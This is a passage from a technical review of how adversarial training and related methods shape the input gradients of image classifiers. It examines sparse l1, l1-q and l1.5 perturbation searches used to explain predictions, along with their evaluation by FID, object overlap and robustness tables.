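| Spambase (tabular) | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The two methods did about equally well with one-layer models on tabular data, but only adversarial training had much effect with deep networks on images. Sparse weights are apparently not enough to make a deep network's explanations sparse, which fits the view that adversarial training penalises the gradient itself. The gains on images are modest, though, and integrated gradients are an indirect guide to perturbations because they also depend on the image's brightness.

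### A theorem for two-layer networks

In October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory beyond linear models. They analysed networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes, 0 and 1, using a variant of adversarial training. The variant minimises a sum of three terms:

1. The ordinary loss on the unchanged training pictures.
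2. The largest harmful change in the score within the budget, averaged over the pictures. This is a rise for pictures of class 0 and a fall for pictures of class 1.
3. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$.

Suppose a picture of class 0 has a score of 0.2, and the worst perturbation within the budget raises it to 0.5. The second term then adds 0.3. If the loss is the absolute error and scores stay between 0 and 1, the first two terms add up to 0.5, the loss on the worst perturbed picture, so the variant matches standard adversarial training apart from the weight decay. The two methods differ with cross-entropy, the usual loss, but Lunk and colleagues used it in their experiments and found that the methods gave similar results.

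The theorem describes a limit in which the training set and the hidden layer grow without bound while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero, with their ratio $\lambda/\varepsilon$ approaching a fixed positive number $\alpha$. One permitted schedule, for $n$ training pictures, uses $n$ hidden units and sets both $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ to $n^{-1/3}$. The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then converge to a classifier $f$ that has the lowest achievable average loss. If several classifiers achieve it, training selects one that minimises

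$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx \;+\; \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

for an l-infinity budget. The first term is the l1 norm of the gradient, averaged over the data distribution $\mu$. The second is the Barron semi-norm, which measures how much weight decay a very wide network would incur to represent $f$. For other budgets the dual norm replaces the l1 norm.

The theorem shows which quantity adversarial training minimises in this limit, but it does not bound how many gradient values will be small. The expectation that many will be small rests on the known tendency of l1 penalties to give sparse solutions. The penalty is also averaged over pictures, so it can be low if the score is flat around most pictures and changes only near the boundary between the classes.

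Lunk and colleagues illustrate the selection with points in a square. In the middle of the square the two labels are equally likely, so no boundary there is more accurate than another. Ordinary training produced a wildly oscillating boundary in this region. Training with an l-infinity budget produced a boundary that ran largely parallel to the axes, and where it did, the gradient had only one sizeable component. With an l2 budget, the boundary was roughly diagonal.

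The proof assumes that training comes very close to the best possible solution, which nobody can guarantee for a real network. It also assumes that the data have a continuous density that is positive throughout the region considered. Photographs hardly fit this assumption, since almost every random combination of pixel values is noise. The theorem does not cover deep networks, more than two classes, or standard adversarial training with cross-entropy, though Lunk and colleagues expect similar results for them.

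### Small gradients and sparse gradients

The same researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several l-infinity budgets, five times each, and examined existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. Networks trained with larger budgets had gradients with a smaller l1 norm and a larger share of values below a fixed threshold. Even small budgets that hardly affected accuracy had these effects.

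Neither measurement shows that the gradients became sparse. Dividing the gradient (8, 4, 2, 1) by ten keeps its pattern but raises the share of values below a threshold of 1 from none to all. Since adversarial training penalises the size of the gradient, the number of values below a fixed threshold is likely to rise whether or not the gradient becomes more concentrated in a few values.

*Hoyer sparsity* avoids this problem. For a gradient with $d$ values it is

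$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

which is 0 when all values have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is non-zero. Multiplying the gradient by a constant changes both norms equally, so the score stays the same. It is 0.37 for (8, 4, 2, 1) and for its tenth. For the weights (1, 0.001, −0.001, 0.001) it is 0.997, while for the l-infinity step computed from them it is 0. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, found that both the Gini index and the Hoyer measure meet all six of their criteria when the number of values is fixed, as it is for pictures of one size.

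Hoyer sparsity also rose with the l-infinity budget on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which is much better evidence that l-infinity training concentrates the gradient. When Lunk and colleagues trained with l2 budgets, the l1 norm of the gradient changed, but Hoyer sparsity did not rise, and it fell somewhat at larger budgets. Weight decay alone had little effect. The dual-norm argument predicts this difference between l-infinity and l2 training.

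It is safer to call a robust network's gradients "sparser than an ordinary network's" than simply "sparse". For two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the variant in the theorem. If an image's 3,072 gradient values were drawn independently from a bell curve, the score would be about 0.21, and the largest 1% of the values would hold less than 4% of the total. The gradients of these robust networks are therefore about as concentrated as random noise, though deeper networks may well have sparser ones.

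On ImageNet, Lunk and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained on an l-infinity budget of 1/255. The robust network's gradient values clustered much more tightly around zero, but again very few were exactly zero. That is enough to make the l-infinity perturbation dense. It also fits Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's earlier finding that l-infinity perturbations nearly fill their budget on adversarially trained networks.

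The caption to the paper's opening comparison of saliency maps conflicts with these measurements. It describes the maps converging to a sparse one as the budget decreases, but the measured sparsity increases with the budget. This description seems to come from the theorem's limit, in which the budget shrinks as the training set grows. But the theorem requires the budget to shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, so that it stays large compared with the random error of a finite training set. Shrinking the budget on a fixed training set eventually breaks this condition and leads back to ordinary training. The caption also concerns only one photograph, with each map rescaled to its own range, so the averages over many pictures are more reliable.

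Adversarial training penalises the gradient of the loss for the correct label, and the theory covers the gradient of the correct class. This does not directly address explanations that push a picture towards another class. Lunk and colleagues did try "goldfish" and "tennis ball" as target classes for a photograph of a hummingbird, and the robust networks' maps were again sparser and more structured than the standard network's, but this was only one photograph.

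### Why robust gradients look like anything at all

A sparse gradient is not necessarily meaningful. For example, a gradient that was large only at a hundred scattered pixels of sky would be very sparse, but nobody could read it. A gradient can also be meaningful without being sparse. Tsipras and colleagues got recognisable animals from ImageNet classifiers trained with an l2 budget, and this kind of training did not raise Hoyer sparsity on CIFAR-10. The comparison is indirect because the networks differ, but it suggests that something other than sparsity makes gradients readable.

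Input gradients that follow features people also see are called *perceptually aligned*. Robust classifiers may have them partly because adversarial training constrains the gradient. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* points out that the attack in the training loss depends on the gradient, so arbitrary changes to a robust classifier's gradients would affect that loss. This explains why the gradients are not arbitrary, but not why they resemble fur or minarets.

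#### Staying close to real photographs

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) assumes that photographs lie on a thin, curved surface, called a *manifold*, in the space of all possible pixel combinations. From a photograph of a dog, a few directions lead along the surface to other plausible photographs, such as one with an ear raised, but most lead off it into noise. Lunk and colleagues assume that the data have a density that is positive everywhere, which is nearly the opposite, so the two theories are not easy to combine.

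Adding very small random noise $u$ to a photograph changes the classifier's score by about $g\cdot u$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score. The average squared change is proportional to the squared length of $g$, so the share of it caused by noise off the manifold equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. If off-manifold noise barely changes the score, the gradient must point almost entirely towards other plausible photographs.

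This equivalence is simple algebra. It is harder to explain why adversarial training should reduce off-manifold sensitivity in particular, since its penalty treats all directions the same. Srinivas and colleagues argue, without claiming a proof, that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so the penalty conflicts with accuracy there. They say the penalty can reduce sensitivity off the manifold without hurting accuracy, because there are no training pictures there.

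To test it, they estimated the manifold of CIFAR-10 with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them. They then trained classifiers to different degrees of robustness, using l2 adversarial training and several other methods. As robustness increased, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Still stronger training also reduced sensitivity along the manifold, and accuracy dropped steeply.

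The gradients looked most natural at intermediate levels of robustness. Srinivas and colleagues compared them with the directions in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change a picture to make it more probable. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked and then declined, so the most robust classifier is not necessarily the best one to explain. They used an automatic measure of visual similarity, and no people judged the gradients.

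The account also does not easily explain the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. These patterns help predict the class of ordinary photographs, so they seem to belong to the manifold, yet people cannot see them. Closeness to real photographs may therefore be necessary for a readable gradient but not sufficient.

Srinivas and colleagues narrow the claim by dividing each picture into a *signal*, which carries information about the class, and a *distractor*, which carries none. In photos of cats and dogs against unrelated backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. They prove that an ideal classifier's gradients follow only the signal, and hypothesise that people find gradients readable exactly when the gradients do this. In one test, the images showed digits next to an uninformative letter "A". Relative to noise on the digit, noise on the letter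 affected a robust network much less than it affected a standard one.

By this definition, a watermark that appears mainly on pictures of one class is part of the signal, and the background can be too. With many diverse classes, almost everything in a picture may carry some information about the class, and Srinivas and colleagues note that even an ideal classifier's gradient would then not single anything out. A dense gradient could therefore accurately show what the classifier uses. Zaher and colleagues cite the off-manifold account as a reason for using robust networks in their method, but that account does not guarantee that the features shown belong to the object.

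#### Smoothness

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) give a simpler account in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*. They split the approximate training loss into the ordinary loss, which positions the boundary between the classes, and a gradient penalty, which makes the classifier's output change smoothly. They hypothesise that the two together are sufficient for recognisable perturbations. Smoothness helps because it makes a search that follows gradients less likely to get stuck at a meaningless point far from the data.

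The researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks in different ways and ran 2,048 search steps from random noise towards each class, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. A network trained with only a gradient penalty gave pictures with recognisable parts, such as tyres, a mast or something like antlers. Adversarial training gave more convincing whole objects. The pictures from a standard network were mostly unrecognisable, although the researchers could identify a few once they knew the target class, which is a good reason not to tell participants in recognition tests the target class.

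TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for a picture and its perturbed copy. With an extremely high penalty, the network learned to classify every picture as a ship. No perturbation could change its output, so it was perfectly robust, but its gradients were meaningless. Smoothness without accuracy is therefore not enough to make gradients meaningful. At an ordinary penalty, TRADES gave the most robust network in the study, yet its pictures seemed less recognisable than those from standard adversarial training.

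The researchers made all of these judgements by looking at their own pictures, with one training run per method. Helland and VanHoudnos avoid the word "interpretability" because they doubt that a recognisable picture explains how the classifier decides. Their perturbations towards "horse" often included a rider, which is easy to recognise and helps to predict the class but is not part of a horse. Roughly 20% of the horses in the training set have riders.

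#### Averaging over noise

If smoothness matters, other ways of producing it should also work. *Randomized smoothing* adds many samples of random noise to a picture and averages the network's outputs. This makes it possible to guarantee, with high probability, that the answer stays the same within some l2 distance. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, applied randomized smoothing to an ImageNet network trained on noisy pictures but not adversarial ones. With an l2 budget of 40, the perturbed pictures took on features of the target class, much as they did for an adversarially trained network.

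Adversarial training is therefore not essential. At a noise level of 0.25, the search tended to scatter features of the target class across the image, while at 1.00 it tended to produce a single coherent object. The results were often only partly coherent, as in one image of several overlapping solar dishes. Kaur and colleagues showed examples but did not determine the cause.

The gradient of a smoothed classifier is the average of the original network's gradients over noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad uses the same averaging to clean up saliency maps. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, tested how it changes the maps of standard networks on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The more noisy copies they averaged, the more the map of a standard ResNet-50 resembled the plain gradient map of a robust ResNet-50, even though the two networks had different weights and accuracy. Structural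 similarity rose by a factor of up to about 1.4. A clean averaged map therefore fairly describes the smoothed classifier, but it can mislead someone who thinks it describes the original network.

Robust classifiers need less of this cleaning. Bansal and colleagues found visible outlines of objects in their plain gradient maps, and adding noise to the photograph changed these maps far less than it changed those of standard classifiers. The rank correlation between the maps before and after adding noise was about 36 times as high. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the standard classifiers must have averaged below 0.03, so their maps before and after were practically unrelated.

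Stability is useful in an explanation, but it adds little evidence that the explanation is right. Chalasani and colleagues proved that, for one-layer models, penalising the largest change in attributions under input perturbations within an l-infinity budget gives exactly the adversarial training loss. Robust models of this kind therefore have stable explanations, whatever features they have learned.

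#### Training the gradients directly

All of these studies make a classifier robust or smooth and then look at its gradients. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, instead shaped the gradients and then tested for robustness. They trained networks on unperturbed pictures only, with an extra loss that pushes input gradients towards chosen directions. Some directions were crude, such as from the picture towards one arbitrary training picture of the target class, or towards the average of that class. Others were the difference between a diffusion model's estimate for the target class and its estimate for pictures in general. This subtraction removes what all classes have in common, a step that Srinivas and colleagues did not take in their comparison.

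The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with and without strong attacks.

| Training | No attack | l2, 0.5 | l-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Towards one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Diffusion-model directions | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial training, l2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |

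Training the gradients made the networks much more robust without any adversarial examples, but considerably less accurate on ordinary images. When Ganz and colleagues gave the extra loss more weight, the perturbed pictures looked more like the target class and robustness increased. Evidently, each of these two properties promotes the other.

The experiment leaves uncertain whether the network became robust because its gradients aligned with human perception. Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye, and the direction towards one arbitrary picture is a poor model of how a person would turn a frog into a ship. Training the gradients to point in that direction still raised accuracy under the l2 attack from zero to 46.6%. Perhaps any consistent set of directions would make the gradients smooth enough to resist small attacks. A test could assign each class a fixed pattern of random noise and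 train the gradients to point towards that. If the resulting network were just as robust, the benefit would come from consistency, and the gradients' resemblance to ships and frogs would need a separate explanation.

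## How can the change be confined to fewer pixels?

The l1 norm should give the sparsest explanations, because the best single l1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient. In practice, these explanations are too sparse to read and too slow to compute. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis instead changed many values at each step, while Boreiko and colleagues switched to the l1.5 norm.

### One value per step

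With an l1 budget, researchers often use the Frank-Wolfe method, whose update towards the best single step $s$ is

$$\delta \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\delta + \gamma\, s, \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

Both $\delta$ and $s$ fit the budget, so every point between them does too, and the method never has to shrink a perturbation to fit it. But each $s$ changes only one value, so $K$ steps can change at most $K$ values. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, found that on small CIFAR-10 images an average of 1 value had changed after one step and 2.78 after ten. Searches for explanations usually take between 30 and 75 steps. Changing 1% of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image would take at least 1,505, each with a new gradient.

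Projected gradient descent had the opposite problem in the same experiment. After ten steps it had changed 2,957 of the 3,072 values on average, but the l1 budget was only 0.25, so each change was tiny. It lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94.4% to 94.2%, while the Frank-Wolfe attack lowered it to 92.1%.

Brightness must stay between 0 and 1, so a large l1 budget can't all go to a single value. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derives the best step within these limits. Starting with the value that has the largest gradient magnitude, the step moves each value to 0 or 1, whichever helps, until the budget runs out. If the gradient is (8, 4, 2, 1), the values have room to rise by 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, and the budget is 1, the step is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0).

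In a picture of random values, each value can move by 0.5 on average before it reaches the limit of its range, so a budget of $\varepsilon$ is enough to change roughly $2\varepsilon$ values. A budget of 400 is enough for about 800 values, or 0.5% of the picture. All but one of them end at the limit, which explains the extreme colours in l1 explanations. For example, a dark pixel becomes a bright red dot if only its red value goes to 1. Boreiko and colleagues found such dots when they used an l1 budget to push a misclassified photograph of a dung beetle towards its correct class.

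One remedy would be to cap the change to each value. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested such caps on adversarial attacks in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* With a cap of 4/255, an l1 attack on a standard ImageNet network succeeded on 85% of pictures, against 89% without the cap. At equal l1 size, the cap reduced the median largest change from 0.46 to 0.016 and raised the effective number of changed values, $(\|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_2)^2$, from 215 to about 1,770. The cap has to apply during the search. On CIFAR-10, trimming a finished perturbation to a cap of 16/255 gave a success rate of 47%, while searching under that cap gave 92%.

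It is risky to read an l1 perturbation as a map of the pixels that matter, because an l1 budget limits the total change but not how it is spread across pixels. On standard classifiers, spreading the change much more evenly worked nearly as well. Results on robust classifiers were mixed. For an l-infinity-trained network on ImageNet, one attack's success rate fell by more than 5% under every per-pixel cap, while another's did not fall at a cap of 4/255.

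### The l1-q method

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis call their faster method *l1-q*. At each step it:

1. computes the input gradient at the current picture;
2. keeps the share $q$ of the values with the largest gradients and sets the rest to zero;
3. replaces each value it has kept by its sign, +1 or −1;
4. divides by the number of values kept, so that the absolute changes add up to 1;
5. scales the result and adds it to the perturbation.

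For the gradient (8, 4, 2, 1) and a $q$ of one half, the fourth operation gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). This raises $\log p_k$ by 6 for each unit of l1 budget, compared with 8 if the whole change goes to the first value and 3.75 if it is split equally among all four. So l1-q gains less per step than plain l1 but changes many values at once. With $q$ at 100% the step points in the same direction as the l-infinity step, and with $q$ small enough to keep one value it is the plain l1 step. Like l-infinity, l1-q changes all the values it keeps by the same amount, whatever the sizes of their gradients.

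Attacks already used this kind of step. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found the l1 version of projected gradient descent highly inefficient and proposed SLIDE, which also takes the signs of the largest gradient values. Croce and Hein later let the number of changed values adapt during the search, starting at a fifth of the picture and decreasing from there. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use sparse Frank-Wolfe perturbations to explain the predictions of robust classifiers.

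The share $q$ determines how many values each step changes, but only indirectly how many the finished perturbation changes. With $q$ at 1%, one step changes 1,505 values. If every step changed different values, 30 steps would change up to 45,000, or 30% of the values in the image. The steps probably change many of the same values, but Roberts and Tsiligkaridis report neither the $q$ they used nor the sparsity of the results.

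As printed, the pseudocode cannot have produced the pictures. It takes a budget $\varepsilon$ as input but never uses it, and it adds up the steps where Frank-Wolfe would average them. Each step has an l1 size below 1, so 30 steps add up to at most 26, while the stated budget for the pictures was about 13,600. The steps also follow the gradient of the loss upwards, although the stated goal is to minimise the loss. The actual program presumably scaled the steps and reversed the sign, but anyone reproducing the method has to guess how.

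More generally, a large gradient does not guarantee a large effect. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attacks that may change a few pixels to any colour. On two robust ImageNet networks, the 0.1% of pixels with the best predicted effect should have reduced the classifier's margin (the correct class's lead over its nearest rival) by 0.07 to 0.08, but changing them increased it by 0.02 to 0.05 on average. The gradient's linear approximation is accurate only for small changes, and turning a pixel from black to white is a large one. The plain l1 step is the most prone to this error because it makes the largest changes to the fewest values. l1-q can keep the individual changes smaller by spreading each step over many values, which may be as useful as its speed.

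### What the l1-q pictures show

Roberts and Tsiligkaridis used l1-q to draw four ImageNet classes on random noise, with a ResNet-50 trained against l2 attacks. Each picture took less than a second. For "mushroom", l1-q produced whole mushrooms with caps and stems, while an l2 search produced mostly gill texture. Both methods produced blue colouring and striped wings for "jay", and the horn for "rhinoceros beetle". Roberts and Tsiligkaridis describe the l1-q drawings as more localised and the l2 drawings as richer in texture.

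This is the only clear evidence for l1-q. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis present the method as a way to explain mistakes, but their figure on mistakes, which includes the mosque and the sidewinder, is captioned as using an l2 attack with a budget of 12. If the caption is right, the paper contains no l1-q explanation of a mistake. They also report no test with users, and they chose the examples with what they call minimal curation.

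The comparison with l2 also suffers from the much larger l1 budget, which was $\sqrt d \approx 388$ times the l2 budget of 35. Roberts and Tsiligkaridis say that this scaling makes the corners of the l1 region meet the l2 region. For any perturbation of $d$ values,

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_1 \;\le\; \sqrt d\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The right-hand inequality means that every perturbation with an l2 size of at most 35 has an l1 size of at most about 13,600. The l1 region therefore contains the whole l2 region and much more. The two regions touch at the centres of the l1 region's faces, where every value changes by the same amount. The l1 region's corners, where only one value changes, are 388 times as far from the centre as the l2 region's boundary. With an l1 limit of 35, the corners would lie on that boundary and the rest of the l1 region would lie inside it.

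The l1-q search could thus have returned the l2 picture but returned a more localised one, so the difference is at least partly due to the method, even if the larger budget also contributed. A fairer comparison would adjust the l1 budget until the two perturbations had about the same l2 size, or until the classifier was equally confident in both pictures.

### A norm between l1 and l2

Boreiko and colleagues chose $p=1.5$ to produce changes between the isolated dots of l1 and the whole-image changes of l2. Under l1.5, the best step changes values with strong gradients most, but also changes nearby values with weaker gradients, so an edge or a spot can appear as a connected shape. 1.5 is a reasonable middle value, but they compared it only with 1 and 2, so 1.3 or 1.7 might work as well or better.

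The new norm rules out projected gradient descent, because no efficient method is available for finding the nearest perturbation that fits an l1.5 budget. Boreiko and colleagues therefore used Frank-Wolfe, which only needs the best single step, and derived a formula for that step that includes the brightness limits. Let $w$ be the gradient of $\log p_k$ at the current picture and $r_i$ the distance from value $i$ of the original picture to black or white, whichever lies in the direction of $w_i$. Then

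$$\delta_i = \text{sign}(w_i)\,\min\left\{ r_i,\; \left(\frac{|w_i|}{p\,\mu}\right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}} \right\}$$

The number $\mu$ is the same for every value and is set so that the perturbation uses the whole budget, unless the brightness limits prevent this. A computer can find it by sorting the values once.

For the same gradient (8, 4, 2, 1) and an l1.5 budget of 0.70, the best step without brightness limits is (0.64, 0.16, 0.04, 0.01). If the first value can rise by only 0.25, earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks would compute this unrestricted step and cut it off at the limit, which gives (0.25, 0.16, 0.04, 0.01) and leaves more than half of the budget unused. The formula instead gives (0.25, 0.55, 0.14, 0.03). In the linear approximation, this step raises $\log p_k$ by 4.5, compared with 2.7 for the cut-off step. On real images the improvement was consistent but small, probably because few values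 reach their limits when $p$ is 1.5.

### Auto-Frank-Wolfe

The remaining choice is $\gamma$, the fraction of the way to move at each step. If it is too large, the search keeps jumping between extreme perturbations, and if it is too small, the search runs out of steps. Earlier attacks used a constant or a fixed declining schedule, which someone had to tune for each classifier and budget. Boreiko and colleagues instead set

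$$\gamma_k = \frac{M}{2+\sqrt k}$$

where $k$ counts the steps from zero and $M$ starts at 2. The first step therefore goes all the way to the best single-step perturbation. At certain checkpoints, the program multiplies $M$ by 0.75 if progress has slowed, using the criteria of an earlier attack called AutoPGD. If $M$ never shrinks, the 75th step still moves 19% of the way. They call the method *Auto-Frank-Wolfe*, run it from five random starting points with 75 steps each, and keep the picture with the highest confidence in the target class.

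With 75 steps, the optimiser reached a higher average log probability than any fixed schedule tested, and with 25 or 125 steps it came second. So its main advantage is that it needs no tuning. For l2 budgets, where both methods can run, AutoPGD reached only slightly higher confidence, so differences between the l1.5 and l2 pictures are unlikely to come from the optimiser.

Boreiko and colleagues chose their ImageNet budgets to give high confidence and visible changes on average. They also checked that the sizes were comparable. The l1.5 perturbations had an average l2 size of 11.0, close to the l2 budget of 12, so this comparison is much fairer than the one between l1-q and l2. In the one example with reported confidences, a Samoyed, the l1 search reached a confidence of only 0.33 in "Pomeranian", while the other two searches exceeded 0.9.

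### How realistic the pictures are

To compare realism over thousands of pictures, Boreiko and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes two sets of pictures, here the altered ones and real photographs, through a standard network called Inception and records the activity in one of its late layers. For each set it computes the mean $m$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of these activations. The score is

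$$\text{FID} = \|m_1-m_2\|_2^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better, and identical sets score zero.

FID compares sets of pictures, so it does not measure whether a particular picture looks real or shows the target class. It also gives good scores to unchanged photographs, since they are perfectly realistic. For example, the standard ResNet-50's l1.5 pictures, which started from ordinary ImageNet photographs, scored 9.4, nearly as good as a robust network's 8.4, even though the changes showed nothing meaningful.

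Boreiko and colleagues therefore added a second test with unusual photographs from two collections, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. These photographs are far from ordinary ImageNet pictures, so leaving them unchanged gives a poor score. The standard network scored 50.3 on this test and the robust one scored 24.3. The researchers say the average of the two tests agrees best with their own impression of the pictures.

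They scored two versions of a robust ResNet-50. The first was trained only against l2 attacks. The second was the same network after three more passes through the training data with l1 and l-infinity attacks, a procedure called multiple-norm fine-tuning.

| Classifier | Starting photographs | l1 | l1.5 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 13.6 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Original | Unusual | 41.6 | 24.3 | 22.8 |
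| Original | Average | 27.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuned | Ordinary | 9.6 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Fine-tuned | Unusual | 35.7 | 22.6 | 23.1 |
| Fine-tuned | Average | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

The l1 pictures are clearly the worst on both networks. The l1.5 pictures are better than the l2 pictures by 0.7 points on the fine-tuned network, but worse by 0.8 on the original. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that l1.5 gives more realistic pictures, but their scores support this only for the fine-tuned network, which they used for most of the paper.

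On CIFAR-10, the difference between l1.5 and l2 was below one point for four of the five classifiers with some robustness. The tables give no margin of error, so gaps this small mean little. The 18 people in the rating study did judge the l1.5 pictures more realistic than the l2 ones, but the study used only the fine-tuned network.

FID also doesn't measure sparsity. Two methods could have equal scores even if one changes only the animal and the other realistically alters the whole scene.

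### How much of the change falls on the object

Boreiko and colleagues measured where the changes fell in their set of 2,048 photographs with hand-marked object outlines. Under l2, 57% of the total change fell on the object, and the changes were on average 14.4 pixels away from it, counting those on the object as zero. The Samoyed's average of 77.8 pixels was more than five times as large, so that photograph is a flattering example of what l1.5 improves. Boreiko and colleagues describe the l1.5 changes as largely on the object or close to it.

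The l1.5 and l2 changes had similar overlap scores, while l1 reached only 0.05. The l1 changes were well placed but covered almost none of the object. For the Samoyed, they were on average 0.04 pixels from the dog.

Some changes outside the outline are legitimate. Turning one animal into another may require longer ears or a different tail, and adding a minaret changes the area beside the dome. The classifier may also rely on background features, and an explanation that never changed the background would hide this. The l1.5 and l2 pictures revealed such features, including watermarks and shark cages, but the l1 pictures had too many artefacts to show them. This is a better reason to prefer l1.5 to l1 than any overlap score.

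### Matching the budget to the classifier

A classifier may be robust to faint changes in every pixel but not to strong changes in a few. In that case, a search that can change only a few pixels will return an ordinary adversarial example made of scattered dots.

In the linear example with four pixel values, l-infinity training favoured the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) over (0.57, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29). An l1 attack with a budget of 0.4 lowers the score by 0.40 for the concentrated weights but by only 0.23 for the spread-out ones. Training that makes gradients sparser can therefore make a classifier more vulnerable to sparse attacks.

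Boreiko and colleagues measured this on six versions of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table lists each network's accuracy under l1.5 attacks with a budget of 12.5 and the average FID of its l1.5 pictures, which were made with a budget of 50.

| Training | Accuracy under l1.5 attack | FID of l1.5 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 29.8 |
| l-infinity | 2.8% | 23.8 |
| l2 | 37.4% | 16.4 |
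| l2, then l1 | 37.9% | 16.3 |
| l-infinity, then several norms | 39.4% | 15.1 |
| l2, then several norms | 40.1% | 14.8 |

The more a network resisted l1.5 attacks, the more realistic its l1.5 pictures were, without exception. The l-infinity network was the most accurate of the robust networks on unmodified photographs, at 62.4%, but its resistance to l1.5 attacks was only 2.8%. A single round of fine-tuning raised that resistance to 39.4% and improved the FID by nearly nine points.

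Fine-tuning the l2 network improved the average FID score of its l1 pictures by 5.0 points, its l1.5 pictures by 1.6, and its l2 pictures by only 0.1. We would expect this if pictures improve in the norms where the classifier has become harder to fool. However, the six networks are not independent, because three are fine-tuned copies of the others, and FID measures realism, not whether the change explains anything.

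The classifier needs to be robust to perturbations that are measured in the same norm as the explanation but are smaller than its full budget. The search then has to make a substantial change to the image before the classifier's output changes. If the classifier were robust to the full budget, no change within that budget could alter its output, and there would be no explanation to show.

Robustness in one norm carries over only partly to others. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with 32 attacks of five types. Compared with l-infinity training, l2 training gave slightly less protection against l-infinity attacks and more against all the others, including l1. An l2-trained network is therefore the safer default for sparse explanations when no fine-tuned one is available.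 Roberts and Tsiligkaridis used an l2-trained network, and mention that l1-trained and l1-q-trained networks on CIFAR-10 gave perturbations that were no more useful, though they show no pictures from those networks.

### Robustness to a handful of pixels

The usual robust classifiers are weak against recent attacks that limit the number of changed pixels, often called the l0 norm, but allow each one to take any colour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that changing 50 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet picture reduced the accuracy of an l-infinity-trained ResNet-50 to 7.7%. The best of the four robust networks had an accuracy of 26.4%. An explanation limited to so few pixels would therefore usually be an attack, even on a classifier that passes the standard robustness tests.

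Training against few-pixel attacks helps. The same attack, changing 20 pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures, gave these accuracies:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy with 20 changed pixels |
|---|---|
| l-infinity (five networks) | 3.1% to 8.5% |
| l2 (four networks) | 6.4% to 11.8% |
| Few-pixel attacks, standard adversarial training | 34.8% |
| Few-pixel attacks, TRADES variant | 58.0% |

Training a classifier against perturbations limited to a few pixels is difficult, however. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, attribute this to abrupt changes in the training loss. After a small update to the network, the worst perturbation can move to entirely different pixels. With an l2 or l-infinity budget, such an update usually alters the worst perturbation only a little.

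Fast training, which uses a one-step attack, can then fail badly. One network trained this way classified 90.4% of pictures correctly under the one-step attack, more than the 77.5% it managed on unmodified pictures, but 0.0% under a strong attack. It had learned to handle the pixels that the one-step attack tends to choose. Training with 20-step attacks avoided this failure but required much more computation. Zhong and colleagues narrowed the gap between one-step and multi-step training by using softer labels and a loss that balances unmodified and attacked pictures.

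The positions of sparse changes may carry some information even when the changes are adversarial. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, computed perturbations that change as few pixels as possible and found that these pixels tended to lie on meaningful parts of the image. The correlation is qualitative, but it suggests that the changed pixels can indicate where a classifier is sensitive, much as a saliency map does. They would not show what has to appear there for the classifier to predict another class.

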